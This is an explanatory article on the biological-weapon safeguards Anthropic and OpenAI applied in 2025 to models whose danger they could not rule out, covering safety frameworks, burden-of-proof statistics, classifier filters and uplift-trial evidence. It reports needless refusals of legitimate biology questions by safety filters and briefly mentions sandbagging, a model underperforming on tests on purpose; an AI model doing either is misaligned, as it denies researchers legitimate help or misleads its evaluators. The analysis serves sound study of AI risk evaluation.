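# Biological safeguards for AI models whose danger could not be ruled out

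## The decisions of 2025 and the safety frameworks behind them

Biological safeguards are the technical and organisational measures a developer uses to try to keep its AI models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The simplest is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. In 2025 two American companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), applied much stronger safeguards to new models, though neither had shown that its model was dangerous enough to need them.

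Anthropic acted first. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its set of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state actors. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections", and it left open removing them if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

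OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user. The company treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. In biology, High capability is OpenAI's threshold for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the launch, acknowledged that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice". Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product with a High rating for biological risk, but explained the rating as meaning that the model can give novices meaningful help, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

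Both companies had made a cannot-rule-out determination, meaning each decided to apply a threshold's safeguards because it could not show that its model was below the threshold.

### Frameworks, thresholds and if-then commitments

A frontier safety framework is a public document where a developer of the most advanced models states which abilities would make a model too dangerous for ordinary protections, how the company will test for them, and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks are company policies, not laws, and Anthropic (2026) describes its own as voluntary.

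The central part of such a framework is an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the developer will have certain protections in place before it goes further. The developer writes down in advance the level at which it says stronger safeguards are needed, called the capability threshold. It also lists the safeguards or sets a standard that they must meet. The company makes this promise before it knows which model will trigger it, so a particular launch date cannot yet influence its judgement.

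Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out. Under it, Anthropic tests its models routinely and must fully assess a model once it is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully assessed. A model meets that condition if its gain is equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in algorithms), or if six months' worth of better fine-tuning and prompting techniques have accumulated. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the model is far enough below the thresholds. If they cannot conclude that it is, Anthropic must establish that its safeguards meet the ASL-3 standard and, separately, that the model does not need the next level up, ASL-4.

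If the safeguards are not ready, the policy allows Anthropic to first use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers in one field. If those measures fail, the company must withdraw the model from use or, where the problem is security, delete its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. It must also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater ability until the ASL-3 security standard is in place.

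Two of Anthropic's thresholds from this period concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CBRN-3 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them, and it requires ASL-3. CBRN-4 is the ability to substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4. OpenAI's High capability level roughly corresponds to CBRN-3, and OpenAI has a higher level called Critical. Anthropic's threshold covers all four classes of weapon, while OpenAI groups biology with chemistry and mostly tests biology, reasoning that biological threats could be more severe.

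### Uplift, the novice and the choice of biology

Both thresholds depend on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with what they could do with other tools, such as internet search. A chatbot that repeats an alarming fact from an encyclopaedia gives no uplift, because a search engine would have supplied it too. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the internet as the baseline because it is the most accessible alternative. The company's planning trials therefore compare people who have only the internet with people who also have Claude. In OpenAI's novice test, each participant took one quiz with search engines but no language model and another with ChatGPT agent available.

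This baseline can change over time, because last year's chatbot is one of the "other tools" by the time a new one arrives. Anthropic later fixed the baseline for one threshold, the one for novel weapons. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the point of comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic uses "novice" to mean someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI recruited contractors trained in such fields, but not in biology, to stand in for novices. Novices are a concern because there are many of them. Few people have the training of a professional virologist, so a model that helped only them would add little to the number of people able to do great harm. Anthropic reasons that a model that brought science graduates up to the required level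 could greatly increase that number, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve in step. OpenAI named a second pathway, direct help to experts working with known threats, and also put safeguards against it in place before launch, although its threshold refers only to novices.

A general-purpose model might help with many kinds of crime, but Anthropic gives two main reasons for focusing on biology. The first is severity, since a virus, unlike weapons with local effects, can spread far beyond the place where an attacker releases it. The second is that some material barriers may have fallen. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper, laboratory supplies come in standard kits, and ordinary molecular biology equipment is easy to buy. As materials become easier to get, attackers are limited more by a lack of knowledge and skill, which a language model might supply. Unlike a website, a good enough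 model can answer questions when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. Anthropic describes this as a low-probability, high-impact concern and gives no figure for the probability, so the case for starting with biology rests mostly on how bad the worst outcome would be.

Other developers have reached a similar view. According to Anthropic, every safety framework from a frontier AI laboratory mentioned biological risk by September 2025.

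### What the decisions switched on

After consulting biosecurity specialists, OpenAI and Anthropic both expected a would-be attacker to need help many times over a long period, which OpenAI puts at weeks or months. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the work as skill-intensive, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. The safeguards therefore aim to block sustained, detailed assistance. Anthropic says they are not meant to stop a model from giving out single facts that anyone can look up.

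The most visible new layer consists of real-time classifiers, separate AI models that check what users send and what the main model writes, and intervene when the content is prohibited. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. Its staff first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but related to the threat. They then had a language model generate artificial examples of each group and used them to train the classifiers to block harmful exchanges and allow the rest. Although CBRN-3 covers four classes of weapon, the first classifiers covered only biological weapons.

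OpenAI's filter has two stages. A fast classifier flags content that concerns biology. A slower reasoning model then compares the flagged content with a list of categories to determine whether the user may see it. OpenAI drew up the categories with outside experts, and they range from general scientific explanation to help with weapons. The system checks all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including its calls to outside tools. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse every request for help with weapons and to keep its answers general on dual-use topics, meaning research that serves medicine but could also help an attacker.

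Anthropic also monitors conversations offline, after the real-time classifiers have acted. Offline monitoring can use more computation than a classifier that must answer within moments, so it can judge better, but it acts later. Anthropic uses it to find out how often harmful content gets through and how often the classifiers block harmless content. The company also pays outside researchers to report faults and aims to fix them within days to weeks.

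Creating a biological weapon takes a long time, which gives a company more chances to catch an attacker and close their account. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats to find users who are trying to create a weapon, and it bans them. It also tries to recognise people who return under new accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

Both companies planned filter exemptions for researchers with legitimate reasons to ask sensitive questions. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from certain classifier actions after checking that they are genuine, have basic security and have kept to its usage policy, and it continues to monitor them. OpenAI was still building its equivalent, a "trusted access" programme for fields such as biodefence, when ChatGPT agent launched. The programme would give approved customers detailed answers on dual-use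 topics but still block requests for help with weapons.

The last part of the package protects the weights. Anyone who stole them could run the model on their own machines, without the classifiers, monitors or bans. Anthropic reports more than 100 new security controls. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this gives the company time to notice a theft. ASL-3 is meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. OpenAI lists similar controls in less detail.

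### What the safeguards cost

The clearest published figures on how much the classifiers increase refusals and computing predate both decisions. In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an experimental version of Anthropic's classifiers raised refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about four extra refusals per thousand, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. Those figures are now out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had cut false alarms significantly between the research version and the deployed one, and it called the added computing "moderate", but it gave no figure for either.

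An average over all traffic also hides which users are refused unnecessarily. Most people never ask a chatbot about virology, so these refusals probably fall on a small group, many of them biologists and students with good reasons to ask. On a test set that OpenAI filled with borderline cases, its reasoning monitor had a precision of 0.647, which means that about 35 of every 100 items it flagged as dangerous were acceptable biology. The rate in ordinary use could be quite different. The fast first-stage classifier had a precision of 0.737 on examples that resembled normal traffic, but its false alarms matter less because flagged content only goes on to the second stage for a closer look. OpenAI accepted these errors knowingly, choosing to block some safe requests rather than let a larger number of dangerous ones through. During pre-launch testing, expert testers flagged 25 cases in which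 the product had been needlessly restrictive about safe biology.

Anthropic had expected the ASL-3 security standard to require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, and in May 2025 it counted 5.2 per cent in security and related roles. Neither company has estimated the value of the research that its filters delayed or discouraged, which may well be the safeguards' largest drawback and is certainly the hardest to measure.

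### From the first policy to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. Anthropic (2026) lists the later versions. Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, introduced capability thresholds in their later form. Anthropic released with it a plan for classifiers, monitoring and vetted access that closely resembles the safeguards it activated seven months later. Version 2.1 added CBRN-4 on 31 March 2025. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

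OpenAI made its decision on ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In August it treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 family, the same way, with almost the same wording. In early September, Anthropic was still using the classifiers only on the Claude Opus 4 family.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that dropped the CBRN thresholds and instead distinguished between known and novel chemical or biological weapons. Its 2026 system cards label the two categories CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections that the old thresholds had first required. In Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, it commits to "maintain or improve" them, with classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

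## Showing danger and failing to show safety

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on important tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

A cannot-rule-out determination has three conditions: the developer set a capability threshold in advance, it examined the model and judged the evidence too weak to show that the model is below the threshold, and it applied the threshold's safeguards for that reason. These conditions concern what the developer knows and does and do not establish the model's actual capability, so a determination can be correct even if later research finds the model harmless.

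### Four claims that resemble it

Calling a model dangerous means claiming that it has crossed the threshold. That claim requires positive evidence, such as a high score on a rule-in test, which is hard and realistic enough that success is good evidence of the dangerous ability. A cannot-rule-out determination requires only that the evidence for safety is insufficient.

A developer's determination that it cannot rule out danger does not mean that the model is probably dangerous. Airport staff open a suitcase when they cannot identify an object on the scanner, though nearly all such objects turn out to be harmless. Similarly, a developer may be unable to rule out an ability that it thinks the model is unlikely to have.

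A merely logical possibility of danger is too weak a reason to require the stronger safeguards, because nobody can prove a chatbot harmless with mathematical certainty and every model would therefore need them. Developers accept evidence short of proof, and some models meet that standard. Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below CBRN-3, although it had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that the newest models "might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists. The hedge was accurate, but a reader could take it to mean either a remote possibility or a serious suspicion.

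The last claim, that the developer found no evidence of danger, can be true even if the developer hardly looked. To clear a model, the developer needs evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability, which takes tests that would probably have revealed the ability if it were there. Anthropic did find worrying signs with Claude Opus 4, but they were not enough to settle the question.

### The reversed null hypothesis

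The rule has a close counterpart in statistics. Suppose researchers give two groups of novices internet access and give the second group an AI model as well. Let U be the second group's success rate divided by the first group's. If U is 1, the model gives no help, and if U is 2, it doubles the success rate. The trial produces an estimate of U with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 trials.

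A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers keep unless the data contradict it strongly enough. The usual null hypothesis is that the model gives no uplift (U = 1), and researchers reject it in favour of uplift when the whole confidence interval lies above 1. Under a cannot-rule-out rule, the null hypothesis is that uplift is at or above a margin M (U ≥ M), where M is the smallest uplift that calls for stronger safeguards. The model may ship with baseline safeguards only if researchers reject this hypothesis, which requires the whole interval to lie below M. The table applies both tests to three hypothetical trials, with M set at 2.0.

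| Interval for U | Usual null: no uplift | Reversed null: uplift of 2.0 or more | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.6 | Not rejected | Rejected | Baseline safeguards |
| 1.3 to 3.0 | Rejected | Not rejected | Stronger safeguards, danger not shown |
| 2.4 to 5.0 | Rejected | Not rejected | Stronger safeguards, danger shown |

The interval from 1.3 to 3.0 lies in the middle zone, where results neither rule out the dangerous ability nor confirm it. The developer must act as it would if the interval ran from 2.4 to 5.0, though it knows much less. A model can also pass even when a trial shows that it helps novices. With an interval from 1.2 to 1.7, for example, the model would pass because the help is too small to reach the margin.

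The usual test seldom raises a false alarm, but it can easily miss real uplift if the trial is small. With the null hypothesis reversed and 95 per cent intervals, a model whose true uplift is 2.0 or more has at most about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. The reversed test does not limit the chance of putting heavy safeguards on a harmless model, which will happen often if trials are small.

The same arithmetic shows why "cannot rule out" does not mean "probably dangerous". If the trial is the only information about the model and its errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, an interval from 1.3 to 3.0 leaves a chance of a little under one half that true uplift is 2.0 or more. An interval from 0.9 to 2.1 leaves a chance of about 4 per cent. Neither interval excludes the margin of 2.0, so the developer applies the same safeguards in both cases.

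Medical researchers use this reversal in non-inferiority trials. A company whose new drug is cheaper or gentler than the standard one may want to show only that it works almost as well. The researchers start by assuming that the new drug is worse by at least a margin fixed in advance, and they claim success only if the data contradict that assumption. If they started by assuming no difference, a small trial would probably find none, and the drug would seem to have succeeded.

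In a drug trial comparing two treatments, noise widens the interval and makes a drug less likely to pass, but other faults can make a poor drug more likely to pass. If patients in both groups skip their pills, for example, the two drugs look alike. Similarly, in an uplift trial, weak prompting and participants who barely use the model pull the measured uplift down towards 1, and reversing the null hypothesis does not correct this.

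Neither company's framework bases the decision on one trial and one number. Anthropic's threshold refers to "significantly" helping people, and OpenAI's to "meaningful" assistance. Anthropic says it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and it planned to share this list with government AI safety institutes. Choosing M is partly a value judgement because it depends on how much added risk is acceptable.

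The companies define the comparison more exactly. Anthropic measures CBRN-3 against the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI measures High capability against the tools available in 2021, so neither baseline includes newer chatbots. Anthropic assumes an attacker who has funding and up to a year, and who starts without specialised expertise. It concedes that its comparison is hard to make, because participants in current trials use today's internet.

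### The burden of proof in Anthropic's policy

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force for Claude Opus 4, the company can keep baseline safeguards only if it shows that a model is "unlikely to reach any relevant Capability Thresholds", barring surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving a finished model. "Widely accessible" means available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic allows for foreseeable improvements because someone could fine-tune the model through its products, or steal it, in the months after testing.

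To make the case that the model is safe, Anthropic must map the most likely and most consequential ways to misuse it, and argue convincingly that it has tested for every substantial threat. The tests must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and Anthropic must check that a low score reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test.

The third part is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Researchers must show that they cannot get sufficiently useful results from it, even with enough resources for a fair comparison with realistic attackers. They test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because refusals would hide its full ability. In the last part, staff informally forecast whether further training and better elicitation will raise the scores before the next full round of tests.

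A serious gap in any part of the case can make it fail. A model might score low on every test and still not meet the standard because nobody had examined one plausible route to a weapon. If the case fails, Anthropic promises to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The company thus commits to treating the model as if it has passed the threshold, without asserting that it has. Anthropic's glossary similarly defines ASL-3 as the safeguards required when a model "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate", where ASL-2 is the baseline standard.

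Anthropic still uses similar wording. It deployed a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", where CB-1 is its newer category for known weapons. Readers cannot tell from that phrase alone whether Anthropic had shown that the model had those capabilities or had only failed to rule them out.

In footnote 9 of its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that there might be "a substantial period" when models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company cannot rule out the risk "to our satisfaction". Under this rule, Anthropic may therefore apply stronger safeguards well before models pose the danger those safeguards are meant to address. The footnote also leaves Anthropic to judge its own evidence, though outside experts may comment on it.

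Anthropic's texts are inconsistent about whether the precaution is a duty or a choice. In the body of the policy, the company "will" act as though the model has crossed the threshold, but in the footnote it will "choose" to apply the safeguards. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it is required to strengthen safeguards if it has not yet determined that a model is far enough below the threshold, but a few lines later it wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution".

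The order of events partly explains this. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the protection was necessary. It wanted to be ready before the need arose and to start improving the safeguards through use. It was still assessing Claude Opus 4 when it released the model. The clearest reading is that Anthropic must protect a model once it has tried and failed to rule out the danger, and may do so before it has finished the assessment. The announcement extends the requirement to unfinished assessments. Claude Opus 4 would have received the same safeguards on either reading.

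### Yellow lines and red lines

The rule is older than the 2025 policy. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised to show that a model lacked certain "Red Line Capabilities" or else to act as if the model had them. These were abilities that would create too much risk under baseline safeguards. A yellow line was a test score above which Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had such an ability.

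The yellow line had to be lower than the red line to leave room for error. In the hypothetical trials above, the red line is M, an uplift of 2.0, and the yellow line is the estimate at which the upper end of the interval reaches 2.0. If the interval is as wide as the one from 1.3 to 3.0, the yellow line is at about 1.3.

Anthropic used a yellow line for autonomy when it tested Claude 3 Opus in 2024. The model would cross this line if it succeeded at half of a set of five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A task counted if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The colour scheme confused some readers because the first version of the policy had seemed to set the ASL-3 threshold itself at 50 per cent on tasks like these.

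In October 2024 Anthropic replaced preset tests with an affirmative case for safety. It explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious compared with the real threshold. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer too, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the gap between a model and a threshold should be.

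A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the red lines had become "more implicit and ambiguous", with employees designing and running the tests. Anthropic had conceded part of this point five months earlier in its reflections, writing that setting test thresholds in advance helps a company resist pressure to relax its standards, though the thresholds may be crude or arbitrary. The reversed burden of proof only partly answers the objection. It requires a company to add safeguards if it remains unsure, but a company that wants to release a model quickly may find it easier to conclude that the model is safe when it has set no threshold beforehand.

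### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published three months before ChatGPT agent, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model that has reached High capability. It does not require them when the company cannot tell whether a model has reached that threshold.

OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then considers the results along with all the other evidence, including how reliable the tests are. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as expert testing or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which a committee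 of the board can review.

OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in the real world, and it promises to take that into account. It assesses any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards do not cover, but this standard does not determine which deployments get safeguards. If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards before a formal finding. That condition is harder to meet than "cannot rule out", and it commits the company only to starting the work.

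The framework comes closest to a reversed burden of proof in how it handles sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. One response OpenAI lists is to use a conservative upper bound on the model's true results. This is similar to using the top of a confidence interval, but OpenAI lists it only for sandbagging, in a category still under research.

OpenAI's framework allowed the company to treat ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, but did not require it to. The Safety Advisory Group could find a model below the threshold despite serious doubts without breaking any written rule, because OpenAI never specifies how much to allow for abilities that the tests missed. One could still read the framework as requiring precaution, since an honest assessor who regards every test result as a lower bound should make some allowance for those abilities.

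OpenAI does require safety to be shown when it assesses the safeguards themselves. Before recommending release of a High model, the group must be confident that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. If it is not, it can ask for more tests or stronger measures. The standard is still loose, and the forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the directions for misuse safeguards "fine" but the required level of assurance very unclear.

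OpenAI has since made the same kind of determination in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Repeated decisions of this kind create an expectation, but later leadership could abandon the practice without violating OpenAI's 2025 text. To abandon such a practice, Anthropic would have had to break or amend its 2025 policy, and an amendment at least leaves a public record.

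### Hard cases

Taken literally, the rule would require stronger safeguards on every untested model, since nobody has shown that such a model is below the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the result of the last full assessment in effect also applies to a model that is not notably more capable than the one assessed. OpenAI similarly assumes that versions it distils or fine-tunes from a model it has found to be below High are also below High, unless it has reason to believe their abilities have grown significantly.

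The definition of a cannot-rule-out determination does not strictly apply to an untested model that is notably more capable, because its developer has not tried and failed to show that it is safe. Anthropic's policy calls for a full assessment of such a model, ideally finished within about a month. It makes sense to apply the safeguards in the meantime, because otherwise a developer could avoid them by delaying the tests.

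Suppose a trial of a weak model that almost nobody considers dangerous is so small that the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 4.0. The usual test finds no significant uplift, but the reversed test cannot exclude a fourfold gain. The developer still need not apply ASL-3 safeguards if it has other good evidence of safety, because the determination depends on all the evidence. For example, the model may fail easy biology questions, or a more capable model may already have passed a thorough assessment.

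If the trial were the only evidence, the developer would need a larger one, with the size depending on how close the model is to the margin. Suppose that a fifth of the people with only the internet succeed and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of excluding a twofold uplift. They would need about 130 people in each group if the model gives no help, but about 600 if it raises the success rate by half. This fits Anthropic's remark about Claude Opus 4 that determining a model's status takes longer as it approaches a threshold.

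If a strong model has saturated every test, more participants or repeated runs would not show whether it is dangerous. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Suppose a model scores between 98 and 100 per cent on a set of rule-out tests, on which only a low score would be good evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. The developer knows the score precisely, but the score does not put an upper limit on uplift. It also does not show that the model could guide a novice through the real work, which is harder than the tested tasks.

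This case fits the definition exactly, because the developer cannot show that the model is below the threshold and has not shown that it is above it. But the label gives little idea of how large the danger might be. Models with true uplifts of 1.5 and 10 could both score near 100 per cent, and the developer would say of both that it could not rule out the risk.

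## The evidence on Claude Opus 4

Some of Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4 had saturated in this way, but others had not. The most informative one measured what people could do with the model's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the results for Claude Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Anthropic ran the same biological tests on both models but ruled out CBRN-3 only for Claude Sonnet 4, which kept the baseline safeguards.

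Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training, and some were helpful-only. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so the company put every snapshot's scores into an internal report. A separate team criticised that report before the company's leaders made the decision. Anthropic mostly published results for the final models and withheld some thresholds and scores as too sensitive, so outsiders can see only part of the evidence the leaders had.

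### The planning trial

The closest thing to a direct measurement of uplift was a controlled trial in which novices wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited 8 to 10 people per group through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days. One group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, including its extended thinking mode and research tools, but received no instructions on how to use the software. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps.

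Human uplift trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Based on its threat analysis, Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk at acceptable levels and that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It set these thresholds for a "real-world" trial. A written plan doesn't reflect an attacker's hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence, so it is a much weaker guide to what the attacker could achieve. Anthropic still used similar thresholds for the written trial, to be conservative.

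The estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 2.53, which was within the limit for acceptable risk. That comparison alone would have cleared the model, but Anthropic concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

The estimate's closeness to 2.8 matters because it is uncertain, and rejecting the reversed null hypothesis would require the whole confidence interval to lie below 2.8. Anthropic published no interval for either ratio. A reader can estimate one from the averages, the group sizes and the figures after the ± sign, but Anthropic does not explain in the text what those figures are. The table therefore gives rough 95 per cent intervals for three things they could mean. These intervals are an outside reconstruction, which assumes nine people in each group and errors that are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

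| Meaning of ± | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ruled out at 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (spread of individual scores) | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 | Sonnet 4 only |
| Half the width of a 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 | Neither |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 | Neither |

The top left interval assumes that individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, so the average of nine scores has a standard error of 13 divided by the square root of 9, or about 4.3 points. That is 17 per cent of the internet-only group's average and 7 per cent of the Claude Opus 4 group's. The square root of the sum of the squares of these two percentages is about 0.19, and 1.96 times that is about 0.37. On a logarithmic scale, 0.37 corresponds to a factor of 1.44, so the interval runs from 2.53 divided by 1.44 to 2.53 multiplied by 1.44.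 Most of the uncertainty comes from the internet-only group, so adding people to that group would have narrowed the interval fastest.

The ± figures fit both of Anthropic's decisions only if they are standard deviations. They are very hard to believe as standard errors. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39. For the internet-only group to average 25% with that much spread, the scores would have to be something like 95% for two people and 5% for the other seven. The earlier trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported in February 2025, also supports the standard deviation. Anthropic's own employees averaged 57% ± 20% using that model. In a group of nine, a standard error of 20 points would require a standard deviation of 60, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100.

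The remaining possibility, that the figures are half the width of a 95 per cent interval, is harder to dismiss. It would put the top of Claude Sonnet 4's interval slightly above the bar. Even if the figures are standard deviations, the margin is narrow. With eight people per group, Fieller's method, which is stricter for small samples, raises the upper end for Claude Sonnet 4 from 2.5 to about 2.9. A later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), specifies what its range represents, giving an uplift in accuracy of 4.16 with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

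If the figures are standard deviations and the trial is the only information, Claude Opus 4's true uplift on this task has about a 30 per cent chance of exceeding 2.8. For Claude Sonnet 4 the chance is below 1 per cent. An uplift of 5 is very unlikely for either. On this evidence, Claude Opus 4 was more likely than not on the acceptable side of the bar, but a 30 per cent chance of error is far too high to claim that an unacceptable uplift had been ruled out.

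These ratios compare marks, not success rates. Participants earned marks for partly correct plans, but every participant, with or without Claude, made critical failures, so every group would have scored zero if Deloitte had counted only plans without them. In September 2025 Anthropic added that people with Claude 4 models had "substantially fewer critical failures" than the internet-only group. Anthropic is not sure how a gain in such a trial translates into real uplift, and it relies on an unpublished probabilistic model for its best estimate.

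The marking scheme also had a large effect. In February, Anthropic put the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 2.1, but under Deloitte's updated rubric it was 1.53. That difference is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 4's 2.53 and the threshold of 2.8. If the old rubric had raised Claude Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, which it might not have, the result would have been about 3.5, well above the threshold.

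### A bar of 125 per cent

The upper bar, an uplift of 5, may be impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) noted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, that five times the internet-only score of 25 per cent is 125 per cent. If the maximum score is 100 per cent, the largest possible uplift over that group is 4, and an uplift of 5 would require the internet-only group to average 20 per cent or less. Anthropic does not state the maximum score, and Ho and Berg say that scores above 100 per cent may be possible.

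Anthropic also gave an alternative form of the upper bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, without defining it. Ho and Berg suggest that it could mean the gain in score divided by the assisted group's score. An uplift of 5 would then give a raw uplift of (5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8, so the alternative would be the same bar expressed differently, and equally out of reach. They find a plain difference between the two scores more natural, but a difference of 0.8 would require the assisted group to average 105 per cent.

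Before seeing the results of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, Anthropic recorded that an average score of 80 per cent in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that an average below 50 per cent would suggest that several key steps were wrong. If "raw uplift" loosely refers to that 80 per cent, a model could reach the bar, and Claude Opus 4 missed it by 17 percentage points.

Applying the older thresholds would also separate the two models as Anthropic did. Claude Opus 4's 63 per cent falls between 50 and 80, while Claude Sonnet 4's 42 per cent falls below 50. This may be a coincidence. Anthropic did not repeat these thresholds in May, Deloitte had changed the rubric, and in February Anthropic cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet although its users had averaged 50 and 57 per cent.

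Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, called the thresholds in this trial and in Anthropic's knowledge test "absurd" (Stein-Perlman (2025), *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*). The upper threshold made no difference in May 2025, because Anthropic acted on the lower one. But if the upper threshold was unreachable, the trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but could not show that it was dangerous. That would undermine the trial's use as a rule-in test, although Anthropic writes that rule-in tests typically involve human uplift trials.

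### The other biological tests

The remaining tests gave a mixed picture. Anthropic ran most of them without human participants, scoring the model's own answers.

| Test | Bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
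| Weapons knowledge | Expert level on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Near human level on three |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed bar | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement, not enough to matter |

In the long virology tasks, the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out many connected steps on its own. Anthropic developed the tasks with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science. A score between 50 and 80 per cent put a model in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation.

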